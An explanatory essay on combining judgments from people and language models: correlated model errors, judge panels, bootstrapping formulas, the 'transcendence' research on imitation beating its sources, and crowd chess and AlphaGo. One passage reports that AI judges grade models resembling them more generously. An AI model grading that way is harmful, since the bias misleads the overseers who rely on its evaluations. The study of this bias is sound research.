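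For example, suppose five people guess 80, 90, 110, 120 and 1,000, and the truth is 100. Their average is 280. If discussion gives one random member an extra third of the total influence, there is a four in five chance that the member is someone other than the person who guessed 1,000, and the group's answer falls to between 213 and 227. Otherwise, it rises to 520. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the group gets closer to the truth, which doesn't show how large such failures are. The median of the original guesses is 110, so using the median instead of the average would have helped more than discussion.

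### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can share errors without any contact, because their developers use much of the same text and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

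Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. As models improve, they make fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to choose whom to interview. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently.

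Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity score is 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

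Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

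### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A newer study shows how much shared errors can limit a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
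| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model | 90.5% |
| Union score | 98.4% |

If the models had made errors independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The best member was far more accurate than the average member, so the vote could not match it.

Manrique and colleagues conclude from the union score that the group "knows" the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. The union score is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would score about 98.7%. The researchers also tested only a plain majority vote, so a weighted vote or a vote among only the top few models might have done better.

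Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. A few depended on a document the models did not have or on a court ruling issued after their training, and one had an error in its answer options. Flaws like these can make all the models miss the same question, regardless of how they reason.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) focuses on joint failure, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A vote or router can't get those questions right because it can only choose among the models' answers. Composition can avoid this limit if it joins parts of several answers into a new one.

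| Questions | Models | Best model | Union score | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine the rate of joint failure, as the copying group and the group facing misleading questions illustrate. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of 2.3%. The actual rate was 5.2%, though that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

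The perfect union score in science came largely from the multiple-choice format. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model got right.

Choosing the right model for each question was difficult, even when at least one model had the answer. On an easier mix of questions, perfect routing among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best of the four routers Chen tried achieved about a tenth of that gain, which could have been luck. Another router, a language model, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

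### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use panels of language models to grade the work of other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on four tasks. The first two ask whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Best judge | Panel's majority vote | Prediction if independent | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
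| Does it follow? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Does it follow? (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation fits? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Which reply is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Shared errors also made unanimous agreement less reliable. On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

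Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks. This comparison favours people, because an answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

A panel can beat its best member even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 AI judges, built from different combinations of models and instructions, that checked product information for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent judges but still beat every individual judge. As with doctors and economists, a panel can gain from even the equivalent of two or three independent judges if no member is much better than the others.

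### Choosing members whose errors differ

An obvious remedy is to choose members who make different mistakes. Suppose a forecaster who typically misses by 10 is looking for a partner to average estimates with.

| Partner's typical miss | Correlation of errors | Typical miss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 11.2 |

The most accurate partner barely improves the average, because they mostly make the same errors as the forecaster. The partner who misses by 14 is much more useful, but the one who misses by 20 makes the average worse, as in the earlier example of experts A and B.

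The same trade-off appears with language models. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) chose models from a pool of twelve to answer yes-or-no medical questions. The five most accurate models together were wrong on 17.0% of questions. When the researchers instead chose each new model for how much information it added to those already chosen, the error rate fell to 16.3%. A method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers did no better than choosing by accuracy, because it picked weak models early.

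Chen compared models of similar accuracy and found a somewhat larger gain. Three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Voting usually hurt when the models differed in accuracy. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. Large pools of forecasting bots had the same problem.

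Choosing models from different companies does not reliably add variety. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read each model's verdict from its internal activity and tested how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% versus 9.8% of the time).

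The gain was small because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, they both accept the same one with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each err on 10% of questions, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing each model's error rate to 8%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would also reduce that share to 3.3%.

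### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes most of a group shares a mistake and only a minority knows the right answer. Majority voting then fails, and so does giving more weight to people who agree with others. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule for such cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

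Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% answer "yes" and 35% answer "no". The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia, the state's largest city.

| | Share of the group | Average prediction of how many will say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer "yes" | 65% | 79.5% |
| People who answer "no" | 35% | 70.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 76.4% |

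The group expected 23.6% to say "no", but 35% did, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

The predictions in this example come from a simple model. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it were not, but nobody is certain which is true. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 65%, so it falls between them. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual vote of 65% is below every prediction, and "no" is surprisingly popular. If it is the capital, the actual vote of 90% is above every prediction, and "yes" is surprisingly popular.

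The rule therefore relies on people knowing roughly how others will answer each question. Many who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that other people get it wrong, so they expect "no" to be the minority answer. If they instead assumed that everyone knew the capital, the rule could fail. Suppose they expected only 5% to say "yes", while those who answered "yes" still expected 79.5%. The average prediction would fall to 53.4%, making "yes" the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule would wrongly choose it.

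## Can a model trained to imitate experts outperform all of them?

The methods described so far combine answers that people or models have already given. A model trained on many people's work instead combines their knowledge during training and then gives a single answer. A model trained only to imitate those people may still do better than they do. By 1970 there was evidence that even a simple formula can beat the expert it imitates.

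### A formula fitted to one expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had seen only each patient's 11 scores on a personality test, and had rated the patients from least to most psychotic, with neurosis as the alternative diagnosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each test score by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses.

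For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula predicted the true diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of them still predicted better than the psychologist did.

A formula has the advantage of consistency. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same rating. Its disadvantage is that it misses any insight that a weighted sum cannot express, such as knowing that one score matters only when another is high. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

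expert's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Accuracy here is the correlation with the true diagnoses. R_e is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and R_s is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them. G is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the fitted formula, and C measures what the psychologist gets right beyond any weighted sum. The fitted formula's accuracy is G × R_e.

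For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and R_e was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was their product, 0.31. Multiplying that by R_s, which was 0.77, lowers the psychologist's accuracy to 0.24. The extra insight adds back about 0.05, which brings the total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologists' accuracy slightly more than their extra insight raised it.

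| Who or what judges | Correlation with the true diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 psychologists | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |

Pooling the psychologists' ratings helped more than imitating a single psychologist. Imitating the pooled ratings brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Only two of the 29 formulas clearly beat the best psychologist, and nobody could have identified those two without knowing the true diagnoses.

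### What the formulas learn from experts

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested whether such formulas succeed because they capture an expert's sense of how much each clue matters. Dawes and a colleague made thousands of formulas whose weights were random, except that each clue counted in the right direction. The table shows correlations with the true outcomes.

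| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at the same university | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

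Random weights did about as well as the fitted weights or better, and equal weights did best. The exact weights matter little because different positive weights produce similar rankings. For example, if X and Y are two uncorrelated clues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which clues to look for but poor at combining them. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

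Dawes knew of one published exception. Bank loan officers correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt 74% of the time, compared with 72% for formulas fitted to their judgments. When Goldberg later adjusted some badly skewed financial figures, most of the formulas beat the officers. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined many such studies and found that the formulas were more successful than the people, especially when there was an objective outcome to predict.

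Imitation does not correct a mistake that experts share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn and largely agreed with one another. A formula fitted to their ratings reproduced them closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with actual yield. The experts gave too much weight to ear length, and the formula copied this error.

### Why a perfect copy cannot beat its best source

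Language models learn from many people at once, so they may gain from pooling their judgments as well as from consistency. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when learning from many people lets a model outperform all of them. It defines "transcendence" as achieving a higher average score than the best expert who contributed to the model's training data. The scores are long-run averages, so luck doesn't raise the best expert's score.

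In the paper's mathematical setup, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, and every expert is equally likely to be chosen. A model trained on unlimited data then learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If half the experts give one answer and half give another, the model assigns each answer a probability of 50%.

Such a model cannot outperform the best expert it imitates if it answers by drawing at random from these probabilities. Each answer is in effect that of a randomly chosen expert, so the model's average score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

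The model can do better by always choosing the most likely answer, because this amounts to a majority vote. With the five judges from the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, a model that copies a judge at random would be right 70% of the time, and one that always gives the most common answer would be right 83.7% of the time.

Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are. A common method raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The table shows the effect on three possible chess moves.

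| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

For a yes-or-no question, applying a temperature τ is the same calculation as extremizing from 50% with d equal to 1/τ. But people extremize to get a more accurate probability, and they lower the temperature to make the model choose the leading answer more often.

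Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can beat its best source at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most common answer would also beat that source. The model therefore has the same limits as a majority vote. It can do worse than one outstanding expert among weak ones, and it repeats any mistake that most of its sources make.

They also prove that a model can beat a single expert who sometimes answers at random, which resembles Goldberg's result. Another proof covers specialists who are always right in their own field and answer at random elsewhere. With ten such specialists and yes-or-no questions, the right answer has an average probability of 55%, since one specialist always gives it and the other nine give it half the time. A model that always chooses the most likely answer would therefore always be right.

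The ten similar specialists in an earlier section were right only 60% of the time when they voted because each guessed only once. Zhang and colleagues assume that the training data contain unlimited answers to every question and that the experts guess afresh each time, so their guesses cancel out exactly. Real people usually repeat the same wrong opinion, which makes it much harder for a model to find the specialist's answer this way.

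### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, using games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to continue written records of the moves in a game. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a certain level, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

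| Highest rating in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no clear gain over 1500 |

The model trained on the weakest players gained at least 450 rating points over those players. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage should score about 93%. The models beat the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

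The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If other players would not make the same mistake in that position, the most common move avoids it.

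Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because its sources were too similar. They write that a player rated 1000 can be thought of as "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. To measure diversity, they calculated how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves in positions that appeared often in the data. The score, which is 0 if everyone makes the same move and 1 if all moves are equally common, fell as the rating limit rose.

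This supports their explanation but does not settle it. Better players may agree more simply because they find the best move more often, which also leaves fewer errors to cancel. The measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. A separate simulation gives some support. In it, five simulated experts sorted items into ten categories using slightly wrong versions of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

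Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped language models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. Low temperatures can therefore help outside chess, but the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

### The limits of averaging

Some critics object that "transcendence" is a grand name for ordinary averaging. The crowd at Galton's livestock show also beat nearly all of its members, but few people would call its guess superhuman. The gain disappeared at a rating of 1500, far below that of professional players, so the method may be least useful where the best human experts need help.

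The objection is right about the mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find new solutions a human expert could not. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* takes a similar but more enthusiastic view. It describes language models as a way to extract many people's collective knowledge, which could be valuable even if the models never reason beyond that knowledge.

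The very best players are also hard to imitate because each has played relatively few games. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated about 1890 and 14 versions of it, each trained further on the games of one leading player. The largest of the 14 collections of games had about 2 million positions, compared with 78 billion in the original training. The extra training raised the share of moves that matched the player's by at most 3.2 percentage points, for Hikaru Nakamura, and lowered it by 0.5 points for Bobby Fischer.

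A model might also do better by giving more weight to its better sources. The proof that a perfect copy cannot beat its best source assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer each question, and Zhang and colleagues note that different weights might change the result. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a learning system estimates the skill of each demonstrator it imitates. In a test with a simulated robot and low-skilled demonstrators, these estimates became less accurate when there were fewer demonstrators to compare. Human panels also have difficulty setting weights when they have too few records.

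### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to sources who know about different subjects. It describes three ways a model can beat all of its sources, and these closely match pooling, routing and composition.

| Name | How the model beats its sources | Equivalent in a human group | What the training data must provide |
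|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | It gives the most common answer, so separate errors cancel | Pooling | Sources whose errors differ |
| Selection | It answers each question like the sources who know that subject | Routing | Sources who write mostly about what they know |
| Generalization | It joins facts from different sources | Composition | Facts that connect, and examples of how to connect them |

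To test these ideas on facts that no model had seen before, Abreu and colleagues took a network of real facts and replaced the names with invented ones. Each fact connected two things, such as a person and a birthplace. They then simulated sources, each with a different mix of true and false beliefs, and had them write short paragraphs about what they believed. Finally, they trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The birthplace of this person is ...".

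In the denoising test, every source was right about the same share of the facts and made separate errors on the rest. With 100 sources, each right about 20% of the facts, the model scored over 80%. At a temperature of 1, it scored about the same as a single source.

This is possible because a factual question has only one right answer but many wrong ones. On average, 20 of the 100 sources answer a question correctly. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, each of those gets only two votes. Pooling improved doctors' diagnoses for the same reason. However, the test greatly favours voting because its sources have no common cause of error. If 30 of them had learned the same false fact from one textbook, the false answer would usually get more votes than the right one.

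### Sources who write about what they know

Selection can work even when most people are wrong, as long as the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 70% on a test that covers both fields equally. The table shows how a model trained on their writing would score if each always gives the same answer to the same question.

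| Share of text in each field written by its specialist | Model copies an answer at random | Model gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 58% | 50% |

When two specialists each write most of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text outperforms both, even if it copies answers at random. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that everyone writes equally often about every question, so this result does not contradict it. Choosing the most common answer works even better. It does as well as sending every question to the right specialist, even though the model never learns who wrote what. When the specialists write mostly about each other's fields, the model does worse than either of them.

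Abreu and colleagues prove that a model copying two sources, A and B, in proportion to how much they write can beat both only if the following average is positive:

average of (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (A's share of the text − B's share)

In the first row of the table, the lawyer is 40 percentage points more accurate than the doctor on legal questions and writes 60 percentage points more of the legal text, so the product of the two differences is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both differences are negative for medical questions, so their product is also 0.24, and the average of the two products is 0.24. In the last row, the average is −0.24.

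In the simulation, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how closely the sources kept to subjects they knew. At the strictest setting, a source that was right about 90% of one subject and 5% of another wrote down 90% of its beliefs about the first and 5% of its beliefs about the second. At the loosest setting they tried, it wrote down 92% and 24%. The model did better with stricter sources. With enough sources, its accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% of the facts.

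Real writing does not always meet this condition. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the examples of conspiracy theories, party politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may be the least accurate. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed their supposed traits as facts. Astrologers are the people most likely to answer that question, so a model that imitates them well will give unreliable answers.

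### Joining facts from different sources

Abreu and colleagues tested generalization with questions that no single source could answer because they joined facts from different sources. For example, working out which river runs through a woman's birthplace might require one source for the city where she was born and another for the river. The model learned the separate facts from the sources' paragraphs. It also saw up to 80,000 two-step questions with answers, but each of these joined facts from a single source.

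| Method | Accuracy on questions no source could answer |
|---|---|
| Simple shortcuts, such as naming the river that appears most often | 20% |
| Model answers immediately | 34% |
| The same, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Model writes out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all of the separate facts, so it failed mostly because it didn't combine them. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, but the sources could supply only a limited number of these. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the intermediate step turns composition into routing. Once the model has named the city, each remaining question is one that some source could answer.

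This is modest evidence that a model can do what Don Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The model had one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The questions also specified which facts to connect, whereas Swanson had to work out which connection was worth looking for. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also does not cover the discovery of new skills.

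Experts' written answers often leave out the reasoning behind them. *LeAct* (2026) has a model infer the reasoning that might have led to an expert's actions and learn from both. In games such as simplified poker, a model trained this way copied the expert about as well as one trained by ordinary imitation when memorising was enough, and better when it was not. These comparisons measured how closely the model matched the expert, so they do not show that it could outperform the expert.

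### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham had already set out a broader list in 2023. It includes two mechanisms that go beyond combining what people know:

1. Noise. The model gives a consistent answer where people's answers vary.
2. Specialization. The model answers each question like the people who usually write about it.
3. Interpolation. The model combines different people's answers to reach one that none of them could give.
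4. Priors. The model starts with different assumptions about what patterns are likely, so it may find a pattern that people have missed in their own records.
5. Tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive argument without being able to produce one. A model that learns to predict their reactions can search for something they would rate highly.

Cunningham gives a small example of interpolation with three unknown numbers. Suppose two people know that x + y + z = 8. One also knows that x − y + z = 4, so y must be 2. The other also knows that x + y − z = 6, so z must be 1. Neither can work out x − y − z, but a model that learns from both can calculate that x is 5 and the answer is 2.

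The fourth mechanism was mostly hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of it in a language model. The evidence for the fifth was better. Models trained on people's ratings of summaries produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones about 70% of the time. But Cunningham noted that the human writers may not have been writing to the criteria the raters used.

Cunningham argues that two of the mechanisms, removing noise and combining specialities, can let a model beat the best individual overall. It would need one of the other three mechanisms to beat the best answer any individual gives to each question, which is much like beating the union score. Many tests cannot show whether a model has done this, because they treat human answers as correct by definition.

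The list leaves out speed and scale. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that a model trained to imitate a slow computer algorithm can handle problems far too large for the algorithm. Such a model can do work that its source could not do in practice, even if it is no more accurate on any single problem.

### Does human ability limit a model that predicts human text?

The "imitation ceiling" is one name for the highest performance a system can reach by learning only from what human experts say and do. People disagree about whether this ceiling is close to human ability. The argument for a low ceiling is that human writing contains no undiscovered proofs or facts. A model could predict this writing perfectly by modelling the people who wrote it, so training would never reward it for knowing more than they do.

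The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes after seeing only the product, a model would have to factor it, which may be far beyond any person. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict.

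To predict exactly which error a student will make, a model may also need to understand both the problem and the student's confusion. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actor, who can convincingly make a less able character's mistakes without being equally prone to them. Human writers may also spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a small, fixed amount of calculation per word.

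The strongest reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that training a model on a task with no upper limit does not guarantee unlimited ability. Chess and calculating the digits of pi also leave room for superhuman performance, but a system trained on them may stop improving well before it reaches that level. Critics commenting on Yudkowsky's essay argue that how well a model predicts depends on its design and training, and that his claim that the prediction task is "harder than being an actual human" confuses a task with a level of ability. His defenders answer that he claims only that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and one critic accepts that narrower claim.

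*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors. It argues that human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, so we can infer little about what a system can do from its training task.

Zhang and colleagues' proof is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument because it concerns the answers a model gives, not the knowledge it needs to predict them. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players would reproduce their blunders at a temperature of 1, even if it had learned enough to avoid them. The phrasing of a question may matter for the same reason. Cunningham suggests that a model might learn a pattern in the movements of Venus that no astronomer had noticed. It would give an astronomer's answer if someone asked where Venus would be on a certain date, but it might use the pattern if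 it had to complete a record of where astronomers had observed Venus on that date.

Predicting human text therefore has no built-in limit at human ability, but a model may not use everything it has learned when it imitates a human answer. Experiments are needed to show how far real models get by imitation alone. The chess results show a clear gain over weak players and none over average ones, but the models had only 50 million parameters.

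A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers had stopped training models only to predict human text and also used artificial data, human ratings and other methods. Some systems combine imitation with learning from results. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that starts from imperfect demonstrations and aims to surpass them.

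## Where does pooled human expertise stop?

However well a system combines what people know, it cannot use evidence that nobody has. The imitation ceiling of a system that learns only from human experts therefore cannot be higher than what an ideal reasoner could work out from everything those experts have said and done. This limit is close to the full-information benchmark. It may be a little lower, because experts never write down some of what they know, or a little higher, because old records contain facts that everyone has forgotten.

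An ideal reasoner could still reach many conclusions that no expert has reached, as Don Swanson did with fish oil. Real groups miss the right answer for three reasons. Suppose a panel of doctors has to choose the dose of a new drug for children.

- Missing evidence: no trial has included children, so nobody knows how they respond.
- Shared mistakes: every doctor on the panel relies on the same reference table, which has a misprint.
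- Long reasoning: the right dose follows from chemistry that the doctors already know, but working it out takes more steps than anyone has ever completed.

An ideal reasoner who knew everything the panel knows would complete the long calculation but would still have no data on children. The reasoner would also accept the misprint unless at least one doctor had seen something that contradicted it.

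If experts share an error of logic instead of a false fact, careful reasoning can expose it. Since 1947, mathematicians had wondered whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a "complex structure", which is roughly a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper claimed that it cannot. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that the paper may be one reason people had trouble finding such a structure. Levent Alpöge found one in August 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Two months later, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis, which concerns how quickly some logic problems get harder as they grow, had been a working assumption for many computer scientists. A vote among experts who accepted the paper or the hypothesis would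 only have confirmed the error.

### Crowds against chess champions

Board games show how far human knowledge goes, because players' strength is easy to measure. In 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played chess against Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time, by voting on one move a day. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. An online crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996.

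The 1999 crowd used routing and composition as well as pooling votes. The organisers recruited four young players to recommend moves and set up a forum for discussion. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, recorded every line of play that the forum had examined, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd chose her recommendation every time, even when the other three analysts agreed on a different move.

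The crowd eventually lost the game because it relied on one specialist. Later computer analysis of the endgame proved that the position was still a draw before the crowd's 54th move. The other three analysts recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the crowd followed Krush, whose move lost. The conditions were also uneven, since the crowd used chess programs and Kasparov read its forum.

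A larger crowd did better in 2025, drawing in 32 moves with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player in the world (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Chess.com). The game began from a randomised starting position, and five coaches advised the crowd. The players cast 508,000 votes in six weeks, or about 16,000 per move. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played.

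In *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Paul lists three other games of this kind. Carlsen drew with a crowd in 2002, at the age of 11, and beat another in 2014. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024. None of the six crowds won. Six games are not many, but they suggest that a crowd with expert advice and about a day per move can roughly match the best human players but does not play much better than them.

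### Learning Go from people and from results

Computers have gone far beyond the best human players at Go. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned first from human games and then from playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It started with the rules and random play, and improved by repeating these steps:

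1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, a search uses these figures to explore 1,600 possible continuations. It usually settles on a better move than the network alone would choose.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the real results.
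5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. An equally good network would do so by luck only about 2% of the time.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It matched the human's move a record 60.4% of the time and predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. But it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

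The table compares AlphaGo Zero with earlier versions of the program. On this rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win 75% of games.

| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Human games and self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Human games and self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017 | Human games and self-play | 4,858 |
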